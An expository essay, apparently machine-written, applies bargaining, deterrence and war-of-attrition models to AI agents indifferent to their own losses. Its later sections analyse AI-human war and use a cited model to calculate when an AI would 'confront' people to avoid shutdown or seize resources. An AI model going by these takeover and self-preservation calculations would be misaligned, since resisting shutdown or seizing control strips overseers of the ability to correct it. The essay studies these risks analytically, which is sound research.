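When the range of acceptable deals is narrower, a mistaken estimate is more likely to prevent agreement. Suppose A wrongly believes that its chance of winning is 0.85, while B believes A's chance is 0.6 and would concede a share of up to 0.8 to avoid fighting. If A values its losses from fighting at 0.1, it accepts any share above 0.75, so the two sides can still agree on a share between 0.75 and 0.8. If A does not mind its losses, it demands at least 0.85, and B would rather fight. Russia and Japan had a similar disagreement in 1904.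 According to Fearon, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once.

### How each kind of indifference changes the range

In a hypothetical example, A delivers parcels by drone and is in a dispute with a neighbour over ten stored batteries. Each battery would let A earn 1 point, so the store is worth 10 points. In the model, a loss of 1 point counts as 0.1. A fight would destroy two of A's drones.

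An agent that does not value its drones for their own sake still counts what they would have done. If each would have earned half a point, the agent forgoes 1 point by fighting, so cA is 0.1 and it accepts half the batteries. It bargains exactly like an owner who is fond of his drones and minds losing them by the same amount.

If the two drones are spare, cA is 0 and the agent holds out for 0.6. But an agent that barely minds its losses can be very easy to bargain with if it values the prize even less. An agent with more drones than it needs may also have more batteries than it needs. If the whole store is worth only half a point to it, and fighting would delay deliveries worth 1 point, then cA is 1/0.5 = 2. Its smallest acceptable share is 0.6 − 2, which is below zero, so it would give up the whole store to avoid a fight. Fearon notes that his cost terms are large when a side sees little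 to gain, even if it expects little damage.

With built-in disregard, the result depends on what the designers made the agent disregard. If it ignores only the loss of drones, it bargains as though cA were 0 and demands 0.6, although it would lose 0.1 by fighting. If it has effective disbelief, so that it acts as if it could never be defeated, it bargains as though p were 1. It then demands at least 0.9, the neighbour refuses, and they fight. On average the agent ends up with 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, when it could have had as much as 0.8.

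To an outside observer, this looks like overconfidence. Fearon argues that rational sides who disagree about their chances of winning could in principle settle the disagreement by sharing what they know. Sharing information wouldn't help here, because the agent may already know that its chance is 0.6.

### Not knowing how much the other side minds

Even when both sides agree on who would probably win, they may fight because one of them doesn't know how much the other minds fighting. Suppose A can make one final demand and thinks B's aversion to fighting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. If A demands x, B fights whenever this aversion is less than x − 0.6. A larger demand brings A more if B gives in but makes a fight more likely.

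With these figures, Fearon's formula puts A's best demand at 0.8 − cA/2, where cA is A's cost of fighting. If that cost is 0.4, A demands 0.6 and there is no risk of war. If it is 0.1, A demands 0.75 and the risk is 37.5%. If A doesn't mind fighting at all, it demands 0.8 and accepts a 50% risk. Fearon proves, under fairly general conditions, that there is always some risk of war when A's cost is small enough.

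B may be just as unsure about A. If B makes the final offer, A gets 0.6 when B believes that A doesn't mind losses, but only 0.5 when B believes that A would count its losses from fighting as 0.1. If A does mind losses, it therefore has a reason to pretend that it doesn't, and B has a reason to ignore what A says. In July 1914, for example, Russian officials warned that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. German leaders knew that Russia had a motive to exaggerate, and their secretary of state expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

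A signal that an agent does not mind losses is more convincing if an agent that did mind them would be unwilling to send it. For example, the agent can refuse to make concessions while an opponent destroys its useful equipment. Letting the opponent destroy spare equipment is not a convincing signal because almost any agent would do that, as the message agent did when it let thieves take its first four drones.

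Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with abilities broadly equal to or better than a human's, may have other ways to prove what they want. They could let an opponent inspect copies of them. An agent that really didn't mind losses would gain by allowing this, and the opponent might conclude that an agent that refused had something to hide. But Clifton doubts that inspection would always be possible. Early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other, and a system that stops to build a more transparent successor may fall dangerously behind.

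### Which threats still work

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes between taking something by force and making somebody hand it over. Force, he notes, works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Hurting somebody, by contrast, is useful only if it changes what the victim does, so the victim must have something to lose, must expect the harm and must be able to avoid it by giving way. A machine without feelings can meet these conditions if it has a goal that somebody can set back.

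In *deterrence by punishment*, the defender threatens to inflict losses far greater than anything the attacker could gain (*Beyond deterrence*, 2023). In *deterrence by denial*, the defender tries to stop the attack from succeeding. The Royal Australian Navy (2025) traces the idea of denial to the academic Glenn Snyder, who defined it in 1960.

Suppose an agent is thinking of stealing its neighbour's generator, which would let it do work worth 10 points. An attempt takes time worth 3 points and succeeds with probability 0.8, so the agent expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5 points. The neighbour can threaten to destroy three of the agent's machines after any attempt, post guards who cut the chance of success to 0.2, or threaten to destroy finished work worth 9 points. The table shows what different agents would then expect to gain from an attempt, if each useful machine would have earned 3 points.

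| Neighbour's response | Machines are useful | Machines are spare | Agent disregards losing machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Threat to destroy three machines | −4 | 5 | 5 |
| Guards | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Threat to destroy finished work | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The threat against the machines stops only the agent that has a use for them and takes their loss into account. The guards and the threat against finished work stop all three agents, because both reduce how much each agent can achieve of its goal.

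If the designers had also made the agent disregard the guards, it would go ahead as though its chance of success were still 0.8. The guards would no longer deter it, but they would still stop four out of five attempts. Schelling makes the same point about weeds and floods, that a barrier can work on an opponent that takes no account of it. A defender facing such an agent should expect more attacks and needs guards who can stop them, whereas the sight of a uniform might be enough to keep an ordinary thief away.

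*Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* observes that denial and punishment overlap in practice. Guards who stop a raid may also destroy some of the raiders' machines. An ordinary agent minds both failing and losing machines, so it may be hard to tell which prospect kept it away. With an agent that doesn't mind losing machines, we should count only the guards' ability to stop the raid.

### Threats against the goal

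Threats against an agent's goal can work even if the agent would sacrifice everything it owns. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine someone telling a paperclip-making AI that he controls an infinite universe and will destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it hands over a small amount of resources. The AI may give in even if it thinks there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that he can carry out the threat, because so many paperclips are at stake.

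An agent this easy to exploit has a reason to change. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might alter its utility function so that giving in to blackmail would greatly lower its utility, and let others see the change. They admit that blackmail is hard to define. A barista who refuses to hand over a coffee until the customer pays is also making a demand, and an agent that refused all demands couldn't trade.

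The same method can win a larger share in a negotiation. Suppose two agents must divide $100 or get nothing. If one has altered itself so that it would suffer greatly from getting less than $80, the other will probably let it have $80. But if both have made this change, they both get nothing. Like a commitment to retaliate, the change helps only if the other side sees it in time and hasn't made the same one.

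Clifton describes a proposal called *surrogate goals*, meant to limit the damage when somebody carries out a threat. Designers would deliberately give an AI system something to lose that nobody else needs to care about. For example, the system could respond to threats to simulate clouds just as it responds to threats against the things its overseer values. An opponent could then get its way by threatening to simulate clouds, and if the bargaining failed, it would carry out that harmless threat.

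### Why an offer of resources may fail

An offer can fail for the same reason as a threat. Suppose the neighbour with the generator offers the agent two machines if it stays away. If each machine would earn the agent 3 points, it accepts, because the offer is worth 6 points and it expects only 5 from stealing. An agent that already has spare machines gains nothing from two more, so it refuses. The neighbour would do better to offer that agent electricity, which is what it wanted the generator for.

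An agent that disregards the loss of machines may still accept new ones. Its designers may have removed only its motive to prevent losses, so new machines would earn it points. An opponent could then gain its cooperation by offering it machines, but not by threatening to take them away.

The neighbour may also be afraid to make the offer, because resources that help an agent with its task often also help it in the next dispute. An agent that values resources only as means has no reason to keep them for one purpose. In Fearon's example from 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union and Finland went to war.

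This is a *commitment problem*. Both sides might prefer a deal to a war, but one of them can't be trusted to keep it. The neighbour can reduce the problem by offering results instead of resources. If the agent wants parcels delivered, the neighbour could deliver some itself. That helps the agent's goal as much as an extra drone would, but the agent can't use a delivered parcel to attack anybody.

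### When fighting costs an agent nothing by its own standards

An agent that loses nothing of its own in a fight can still prefer a deal, as the range from 0.6 to 0.8 shows. Clifton calls a conflict costly if there is some other outcome that everyone involved would prefer, so indifference to one's own losses isn't enough to make a conflict costless.

Clifton gives two examples. A purely spiteful agent acts as though its only goal were to minimize another agent's utility. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent forever than accept any settlement other than the one it prefers. Clifton considers such cases "prima facie quite unlikely" and treats them as the extremes of a range of preferences that make conflict more likely. Milder versions of these preferences leave fewer acceptable deals, but still some.

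We can add spite to Fearon's model to see how this happens. Suppose A subtracts s times B's payoff from its own, so that it gains a little whenever B loses. It then accepts any share above

p − (cA − s × cB)/(1 + s).

With p = 0.6, cA = 0.1 and cB = 0.2, an agent without spite (s = 0) accepts as little as half the prize. The smallest acceptable share rises to 0.6 at s = 0.5 and 0.7 at s = 2. As s grows without limit, this share approaches 0.8, the most that B will allow, and the bargaining range shrinks toward zero.

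At s = 0.5, the spiteful agent demands the same share as an agent that is indifferent to its own losses. B can tell them apart by making itself harder to hurt. If B's losses from fighting fall to 0.05, the spiteful agent gets less satisfaction from a fight and will accept a share as small as 0.55, while the indifferent agent still demands 0.6.

Schelling's chapter sets a similar condition for bargaining. In a passage reprinted by the Stimson Center, he writes that there must be some common interest, if only in avoiding mutual damage. When one side doesn't mind damage to itself, the two sides need a different common interest. In Fearon's model, they can have one if B wants to avoid its own losses, provided that A wants a share of what B saves and doesn't prefer to see B suffer.

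Clifton is more worried about how AI systems might acquire spite than about purely spiteful systems. If developers select the systems that do best relative to their opponents, a system can gain by harming a rival even when its own performance suffers. He suggests identifying and removing training environments that reward such harm. A system indifferent to its own losses would be less deterred from acting on spite.

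### War between AI systems and people

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, that can reason strategically, and that have about as much power as people do. It leaves out far more powerful systems because the costs of fighting shrink as one side becomes overwhelmingly strong. In Fearon's terms, the AI's chance of winning (p) is then close to 1 and its cost of fighting (cA) is close to 0, so it demands nearly everything, even if it minds every loss.

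Goldstein says that AI systems may place little value on controlling territory or physical resources, and that a conflict with them might instead be about access to information or control of parts of the internet. There is little record of such conflicts, so he argues that each side would find it hard to predict the winner. If he is right about what AI systems value, threats to seize land might not work. But AI systems run on computers that need buildings and electricity, so an AI that does not value land for itself could still strongly value particular data centres. Goldstein notes that some of these may be inside our cities, where it would be hard to attack them without killing many civilians.

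He also worries that AI systems may have nothing equivalent to civilians or cities. In wars between people, each side has a reason to spare the other's civilians because its own are at risk. If every AI system can fight and none lives in a city, people have nothing similar to spare in return.

Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets a payoff of 0.4. If both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side does best by matching the choice it expects from the other, so it chooses limited war if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

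Now suppose one side doesn't mind the destruction and gets a payoff of 0.3 from total war whatever the other does. It holds back only if it is more than 75% sure the other will too. Restraint remains possible, but it requires much more trust, and neither side has any experience of the other to base that trust on.

AI systems are also likely to become more capable, which creates another commitment problem. Suppose people and an AI have to divide a prize of 1 this year and another next year, and a war now would decide who gets both. People would win with probability 0.7, at a cost of 0.2, so they expect 2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2 from war. By next year, the AI's chance of winning will be 0.9. Even if it lets people have all of this year's prize, it will accept no less than 0.9 − cA next year. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.1 + cA to people.

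If the AI would lose 0.2 by fighting, peace can be worth as much as 1.3 to people, and both sides may prefer it. If the AI doesn't mind losses, peace is worth at most 1.1 to people, so they do better by attacking at once. Because the AI can't promise to accept less when it is stronger, its indifference gives people a reason to start a war that it didn't want.

Goldstein proposes several ways to make war less likely, including limits on the growth of AI capabilities, property and contract rights for AI systems, more trade with them, and a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. The territory is meant to give both sides a recognisable border to respect. A territory would do less to restrain systems that place little value on land, unless it held the computers they run on. Trade seems more promising, because AI systems can ask for whatever their goals require.

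### Threatening to shut an agent down

The most obvious threat people can make against an AI system is to switch it off. In the January preprint *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) calculates when this threat would lead an AI to take over. In the model, the AI earns r points in each time step and has a discount factor γ. While people are in control, they shut it down with probability q after each step. The AI can also "confront" them, in which case it loses C points and one step's earnings but permanently ends the risk of shutdown.

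The value of confronting minus the value of cooperating is

Δ = −C + γr/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − γ(1 − q)).

The second term is what the AI earns after a takeover, from the next step on. The third is what it expects to earn if it cooperates until somebody shuts it down. With γ = 0.99, q = 0.01 and r = 1, these terms are 99 and 50.25. Confronting people is therefore better for the AI if it loses less than 48.75 points by doing so, which is nearly 49 steps' worth of earnings.

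Saklakov doesn't consider an AI that is neutral about shutdown, but we can adapt his formula. If the AI chooses as though nobody will ever shut it down, q becomes 0 and the value of cooperating rises to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The value of taking over minus the value of cooperating is then 99 − 100 − C = −1 − C. The AI doesn't take over even if confrontation does it no harm (C = 0), because it would lose one step's reward and gain nothing it values.

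This result holds only if a takeover does nothing except prevent shutdown. If a takeover also brought the AI more resources and raised its earnings by 20%, the AI would expect 1.2 × 99 = 118.8 from it. That is 18.8 more than 100, so the AI would confront people if doing so cost it less than 18.8. The table gives the highest cost at which each AI would confront people. A negative figure means that the AI would not confront them even at no cost.

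| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown per step | Ordinary AI | AI that disregards shutdown | AI that disregards shutdown, if takeover raises earnings by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 48.75 | −1 | 18.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.74 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.33 | −1 | −0.8 |

Neutrality about shutdown therefore removes the motive that Saklakov studies but leaves the motive to seize useful resources.

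Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability s and that people shut the AI down at once if it fails. With γ = 0.99 and q = 0.01, the ordinary AI then compares 99s − C with 50.25. Even if it loses nothing by confronting people (C = 0), it needs a chance of success above about 51%. If C = 20, it needs about 71%.

An AI that accepts shutdown calmly because it disregards shutdown may also be undeterred by the threat of being shut down after a failed takeover. In the version where a takeover raises earnings by 20%, suppose an attempt uses 10 points and has a 30% chance of success. An ordinary AI expects 0.3 × 118.8 − 10 = 25.64 from trying, much less than the 50.25 it expects from cooperating, so it cooperates. An AI designed with effective disbelief, or with compensation that depends on its choice, compares 108.8 with 100 and tries anyway.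 The result is less clear for an AI trained to have no preference between runs of different lengths, because a failed attempt would lower its score in the shortest runs.

Saklakov then argues that if Δ is zero or more, there is no stable peace, because people will expect the AI to turn on them and will try to shut it down first. But in his game, people can only trust the AI or strike, and the AI can only cooperate or fight, so neither side can make an offer.

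Fearon's model suggests looking for a bargain that both sides prefer to confrontation. If confrontation reduces the ordinary AI's payoff by 20 points, the AI expects 79 points from a takeover and 50.25 from cooperating. People could make cooperation more attractive by raising the AI's earnings by 58%, or by cutting the chance of shutdown from 1% per step to 0.25%. The AI would have to be able to rely on either offer, so people would face a commitment problem. A promise not to switch it off makes no difference to an AI that disregards shutdown, but if that AI values a takeover at 108.8 points and cooperating at 100, a 9% rise in its earnings is enough to make cooperation more attractive.

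### Deals with agents that are easily satisfied

So far, A has always valued half the prize half as much as the whole. Many goals don't work like that, and how an agent values part of the prize can matter more than how much it minds losses. Fearon observes that if both sides dislike risk, some deals are better than war for both of them even when fighting itself causes no losses. The table compares several goals, with A's chance of winning still at 0.6 and B willing to give A at most 0.8 of the prize.

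| A's goal | Smallest share if fighting costs A 0.1 | Smallest share if it costs A nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Every part of the prize is equally useful | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Risk-averse: utility is the square root of the share | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| A needs one tenth and has no use for more | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Risk-seeking: utility is the square of the share | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| A needs the whole prize | 1.00 | 1.00 |

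A risk-averse agent that doesn't mind fighting will settle for a little more than a third of the prize, because a guaranteed share of that size is worth as much to it as a 60% chance of the whole prize. The agent that needs a tenth of the prize is even easier to satisfy, and its minimum is the same whether or not it minds losses.

The agent that needs everything can't agree to any division. Fearon points out that the sides could still draw lots, as Mafia families apparently have done to allocate building contracts. If fighting lowers A's payoff by 0.1, both sides would prefer a lottery that gives A the whole prize with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 to fighting. But Clifton notes that the side that loses the draw has no reason to accept the result unless something commits it to do so.

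An easily satisfied agent also avoids the commitment problem that comes with growing power. In the two-year example, people attacked because the AI would demand at least 0.9 of next year's prize. If the AI needs only 0.1 of the prize each year, it has no reason to ask for more when it gets stronger. People can then keep 0.9 in both years, for a total of 1.8, compared with the 1.2 they expect from war.

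Such an agent can still be dangerous if somebody offers it too little. A 5% share of the prize is worth no more to it than nothing, so it would rather fight with a 60% chance of winning, even if it lost resources worth half the prize by fighting. An opponent who had seen it settle for 10% might assume that it was timid and would settle for 5%.

People also have to know that the AI is easily satisfied. An insatiable AI that expected to become stronger would have good reason to accept a tenth this year and say that it wanted nothing more. Suppose people can't tell which kind of AI they are dealing with, and that an insatiable one that doesn't mind losses would leave them only 0.1 next year. If they make peace, they get 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 with an insatiable AI and 1.8 with an easily satisfied one, compared with 1.2 from war. They do better by making peace if they think there is more than a one-in-four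 chance that the AI is easily satisfied.

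## Who wins a fight against such an agent

If two sides can't agree on a deal and go to war, the result depends on how long each is willing and able to fight. An agent that doesn't mind its losses has an advantage because it is willing to fight longer, but it can lose this advantage by wasting the forces it needs to continue.

### Willingness to go on

Economists study willingness to keep fighting with a game called the war of attrition, which biologists first used to study conflict. Two sides want the same prize, and each loses something for every day the contest lasts. Neither can force the other to quit, and the first to do so leaves the prize to the other.

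Suppose A and B both occupy a warehouse worth 10 points to each, and B loses 1 point a day by staying while A loses nothing. A then never gains by quitting. If B expects A to stay forever, B can only lose points by holding out, so its best reply is to quit at once and leave A the warehouse without a fight.

But A may leave if it is certain that B will never quit, because A then gets nothing whether it stays or leaves. Levin's *Wars of Attrition* (2004) describes both kinds of equilibrium for sides that both lose something by waiting, and a third kind in which each side quits at random. In this mixed equilibrium, B must do equally well by quitting now or waiting a little longer. B loses 1 point a day by waiting, and the prize is worth 10 to it, so A must have a 10% chance of quitting each day. By the same reasoning, B's daily chance of quitting must equal A's daily loss divided by the value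 of the prize to A.

Each side's chance of quitting therefore depends on how much the *other* side minds. If A loses only 0.1 points a day, B needs to quit at only 1% a day to keep A indifferent between staying and quitting, while A still quits at 10% a day. So A wins only about one contest in eleven, although it minds much less than B. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls this equilibrium "quirky" because the stronger side leaves sooner. Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson suggested in 1989 that the weaker side should concede immediately.

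As in the chain-store game, a small doubt about what the other side is like gives a more sensible answer. Suppose each side starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the other will never quit, and becomes more convinced of this as the days pass. Levin shows that the game then has only one equilibrium. Write λ for a side's daily loss divided by the value of its prize, and z for the chance that it never quits. If A is in the stronger position, the chance that B quits at the very start is

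1 − z_B × z_A^(−λ_A/λ_B).

The table compares the two equilibria for a prize worth 10 to each side and a daily loss of 1 for B. Levin assumes positive costs, so the last row extends his formula to a cost of zero.

| A's daily loss | A's chance of winning in the mixed equilibrium | Chance that B quits at once if each side has a 1% chance of never quitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 90% |
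| 0.1 | 9% | 98% |
| 0 | 0% | 99% |

When A's daily loss is 0.5, ordinary versions of A quit at a rate that would make B certain after 46 days that A never quits. Ordinary versions of B quit more slowly, so A would take 92 days to become equally certain about B. But a side that is certain its opponent will never quit has no reason to stay, so both must become certain on the same day. B makes up the difference by quitting at the start nine times out of ten, so a B that stays is much more likely to be one that never quits. When A's loss is zero, every B that is able to quit does so immediately.

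B's reputation can outweigh a moderate difference in losses. If A loses 0.5 points a day, but there is a 20% chance that B never quits and only a 1% chance that A never does, there is a 75% chance that A quits at once. If A loses nothing, B's reputation doesn't help B, because A can keep waiting to see whether B quits.

### What the other side believes

B can respond to A's indifference only if B knows about it. In Myatt's model, neither side knows how much the other values the prize relative to what it loses each day by fighting. Each knows only how likely each possible value is. If very high values are much less likely for one side, that side almost always quits at once when the chance of facing an opponent that never quits is tiny. It may do so even when it values the prize more than its opponent does. An agent that minds its losses very little can therefore give up a prize because other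 agents of its type usually mind a great deal, but an agent that loses nothing by fighting has no such reason to quit.

Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, finds that uncertainty about a side tends to make it stronger. This could help an unfamiliar AI system. If people thought it might not mind its losses, they might give way to it even if it did mind them.

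Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, argue that adding types that never quit picks out one equilibrium only if there is an upper limit to how much a side could value the prize. In their model, as in Myatt's, this value is relative to the cost of fighting, so an agent that loses almost nothing by fighting is like one that values the prize enormously. If its opponent can't rule out that the agent's losses are arbitrarily close to zero, then by their argument several equilibria remain. They also report that Myatt obtains a unique equilibrium for general distributions, so it isn't settled how generally adding these types works.

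In one example of the model, each side's value follows an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit. If both sides have value θ, one will stay for up to γθ²/2 days and the other for up to θ²/(2γ) days, where γ can be any positive number. With θ = 4 and γ = 2, the first side will stay for up to 16 days and the second for up to 4. With γ = 0.5, the figures are reversed. Who wins depends on which side both expect to be more aggressive, and the model doesn't determine that.

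### Losses that remain when the machines are spare

An agent with spare machines may still lose something by fighting. Levin includes delay among the costs of a war of attrition. If A could leave the warehouse and start a job worth 20 points, and each day's delay lowers its value by 1%, A loses 0.2 points on the first day of fighting, even if the fight destroys nothing it needs.

As in bargaining, an agent with machines to spare may also place little value on the prize. An agent that loses 0.1 points a day for a prize worth 1 is no harder to outlast than one that loses 1 point a day for a prize worth 10.

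An agent built to disregard its own losses can be harder to outlast, because it acts as though they were zero even when they are not. B's best reply is to quit, and the agent gets the warehouse. But against an opponent that never quits either, the agent keeps losing points until it has none left.

### When only one side can be defeated

In the basic game, a contest ends only when somebody quits. *One-Sided Games in a War of Attrition* (Asako, 2015) adds the possibility that A defeats B, but B cannot defeat A. Suppose A has a 20% chance per day of defeating B and winning a prize worth 10. Staying then gains A about 2 points a day. If A loses less than 2 points a day, or nothing at all, it always prefers to stay, and the only equilibrium is for B to surrender immediately.

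A may give up if it doesn't know how hard B is to defeat. Suppose B is equally likely to be weak, with a 30% daily chance of defeat, or strong, with a 2% chance. Every day that B survives, it becomes more likely that B is strong. If the prize is worth 10 points and each side loses 1 point per day of fighting, A fights for 3.3 days and then leaves, and both types of B wait for A to leave. Asako shows that A may give up sooner if B has more to lose by fighting, because a B that fights anyway is more likely to be strong.

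If A loses only 0.4 points a day, most weak opponents surrender at the start, and A fights the others for up to 4.6 days. If A loses less than 0.2 points a day, it gains by continuing to fight even a strong opponent, so weak and strong opponents both surrender. The undefeatable side can therefore win without a fight even if it cares somewhat about its losses.

### Running out of forces

An agent that doesn't mind its losses still has to stop fighting when its resources run out. Suppose A is such an agent with supplies for ten days, and B knows this. A will fight until its supplies are gone, so B has to stay for ten days to win. If B loses 1 point a day and the prize is worth 20, B stays and comes out 10 points ahead. If the prize is worth only 8, B would lose more than it gained, so it leaves.

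The calculation is harder if B doesn't know how much A has. *Resource inequality in the war of attrition* examines a game in which each side has a private limit on its resources. In the equilibrium that survives the paper's refinement, sides with more resources always fight, and those with fewer also fight until they run out, to gain a reputation for having more. An opponent can therefore mistake a nearly exhausted agent for one that can fight indefinitely.

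How quickly an agent runs out depends partly on how it uses its forces. In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of this. Suppose that each unit on either side destroys k enemy units per hour and can fire at any of them. If the sides have A and B units, then

dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA.

A² and B² both fall at the rate 2kAB, so the difference between them stays the same. This is Lanchester's *square law*. If 100 units fight 80 equally good ones until one side is gone, the difference is 100² − 80² = 3,600, and the larger side has √3,600 = 60 units left. It loses 40 while destroying 80, because its fire is spread over fewer targets and it faces less fire.

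If the larger side sends its units in two groups of 50, the first group destroys about 18 of the enemy's 80 units before it is gone, leaving √(80² − 50²), or about 62. The second group also loses, leaving the enemy with about 37. The larger side has lost all its units in a battle it would have won with 60 left if they had fought together. To match the enemy while split into two groups, its units would have to be 28% more effective.

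An agent with effective disbelief in losses would make this mistake because it plans as though all of the first 50 units will survive, so it expects to have 100 in the field once the second group arrives. If waiting to assemble them would take even a little time it could use for something else, it sends the first group ahead. An agent that values its units only as means, or that will have no use for them after the battle, still has good reason to keep them together, since each survivor helps to destroy the enemy.

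The mistake doesn't matter if each unit can fight only one enemy at a time, for example in a narrow tunnel. Under Lanchester's *linear law*, equally good sides then lose the same number of units. Whether the 100 units arrive together or in two groups, 20 are left when the enemy's 80 are gone.

Evidence from real battles is mixed. In *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954), Engel fitted the square-law equations to American losses on Iwo Jima and got a close match. But he had no daily figures for Japanese losses, so this was a weak test of how each side's numbers affected the other's losses. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, had daily figures for both sides. None of the standard laws fitted them particularly well or consistently better than the others. The 60 and the 37 are therefore illustrations of why concentrating forces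 can matter, not predictions.

### When a willing side beats a stronger one

Most armies stop before they have lost everything, so indifference to losses can decide a battle. Suppose the side with 100 units withdraws after losing 30, while the side with 80 never withdraws. Under the square law, when the larger side is down to 70 units, the smaller one still has √(70² − 3,600), or about 36. The smaller side has lost more than half its units, but it wins because the larger side withdraws. The larger side would have won if it had been prepared to lose 40.

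An opponent with more units can thus lose to an agent that doesn't mind losing its own. But the smaller side wins here only because it sends its units together, which lets it destroy 30 of the enemy's. If it sent two groups of 40, one after the other, the first would destroy about 8 units and the second about 9 more. The larger side would lose about 18 in total and wouldn't need to withdraw.

Nakao's *Denial vs. Punishment* (2017) examines what each side in a fight should attack. In his model, two sides start with two military units each and fight a series of battles. In each period, a side can attack the enemy's forces, attack something else the enemy values, or surrender. Attacks on forces can destroy a unit, while attacks on other targets hurt the enemy more but can't win a battle. He finds that sides of equal strength attack each other's forces at first. When one side has few forces left,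 its opponent switches to the other targets to make it surrender.

Switching to attacks on value is pointless if the weaker side doesn't mind them. Suppose B has two units left and A has one, and a side's chance of winning a decided battle is proportional to the square of its number of units. If both attack forces, B has a 0.8 probability of winning the next decided battle and a 0.9 probability of winning the war. If B attacks value instead, it can't destroy A's last unit, while A may still destroy one of B's. B should therefore keep attacking A's forces unless it can find something A's goal depends on.

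### Hurting and being hurt

*The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev, 2003) models war as a negotiation between two states over how to divide a steady flow of benefits. They take turns making offers, and after each refusal they can either fight or keep the existing division for another round. Both states know everything about each other and prefer peace to fighting. They may still fight for some time, because each expects its worst possible settlement if it stops first.

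The range of settlements depends on what each side can do to the other. Let s_A and s_B be the existing shares, and v_A and v_B the lowest payoffs that each side's opponent can hold it to by fighting. If both sides are equally patient and care almost as much about later rounds as about the present one, Slantchev's formulas imply that A's eventual share lies between

(s_A + v_A)/2 and s_A + (s_B − v_B)/2.

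A's worst settlement improves when B can hurt A less, and its best settlement improves when A can hurt B more. Slantchev assumes that each side can hurt the other, so only the first row of the table falls within his model. The other rows come from extending the formulas, on the assumption that the two sides start with equal shares and that a side able to hurt its opponent can reduce the opponent's payoff to zero.

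| Who can hurt whom | A's worst settlement | A's best settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Only A can hurt B | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Only B can hurt A | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If B can only destroy machines that A doesn't mind losing, A can't end up with less than it already has. But A can get more only while it has enough forces left to hurt B. An agent that wastes its forces moves from the second row to the fourth. B can hurt A by attacking its goal instead of its machines.

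Slantchev applies this distinction to a remark by Ho Chi Minh, who said he would win even if the enemy killed ten of his men for every one it lost. Slantchev thinks the important part is that the Vietnamese could keep killing the enemy's men, though people usually take the remark as a statement about how much suffering the Vietnamese would accept. He doubts that their accepting ten times as many deaths would have worked if the United States had been able to limit its own losses.

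His account of Japan's surrender in 1945 is similar. Japan still had more than two million armed men, and its military leaders hoped to inflict such heavy losses on an invasion that the Allies would offer better terms. He argues that these leaders were still willing to accept enormous losses, but gave up the plan after the Soviet Union entered the war and Japan's army in Manchuria collapsed, because they could no longer expect to do enough damage. He gives the atomic bombs less weight than the standard explanation does.

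NATO's air campaign over Kosovo was more one-sided. According to Slantchev, air strikes worked partly because Yugoslavia had almost no way to hurt NATO's forces, whereas a ground invasion would have given it one. NATO's aircraft were out of reach, but NATO was not indifferent to losing them. The effect on bargaining is much the same as with indifference. However, an opponent with better weapons can sometimes hit forces that were out of reach, while against an indifferent agent it has to find a different target.

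### Longer contests

Over years, whether an agent replaces its losses affects its position more than single battles do. Suppose two agents start with 100 machines each. One loses 10% of its machines every year and never rebuilds, while the other replaces its losses and grows by 5% a year. After ten years, the first has 35 machines and the second has 163, so the first agent's share of the total has fallen from half to less than a fifth.

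Whether that is a defeat depends on the first agent's goal. If 35 machines are enough to achieve it and the other agent leaves them alone, the first agent has lost nothing it needs. If the other agent wants those machines too, they will be much harder to protect than they would have been ten years earlier.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers whether people could keep their share of influence in a long competition with AI systems that have different goals. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI could use to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources could use a similar one. Suppose people control 99% of all resources and an AI controls 1%. If people divide into 99 groups and each can use the AI's strategy, then by symmetry each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI. Christiano says the assumption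 can fail in several ways.

An AI that doesn't mind losing its machines may have an advantage over a group of people with the same number of machines. It can threaten a long and destructive fight, but the same threat from the people is less believable if they would suffer from carrying it out. People also need food and clean air, so they can't copy a strategy that ruins both. They are more likely to keep up with the AI in peaceful growth, where they can build factories or do research just as it does.

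Indifference to losses can also put an AI at a disadvantage. An AI built to disregard its losses doesn't copy an opponent's precautions, even when it can. People who protect and replace their machines would then gain influence, and the AI would lose it.

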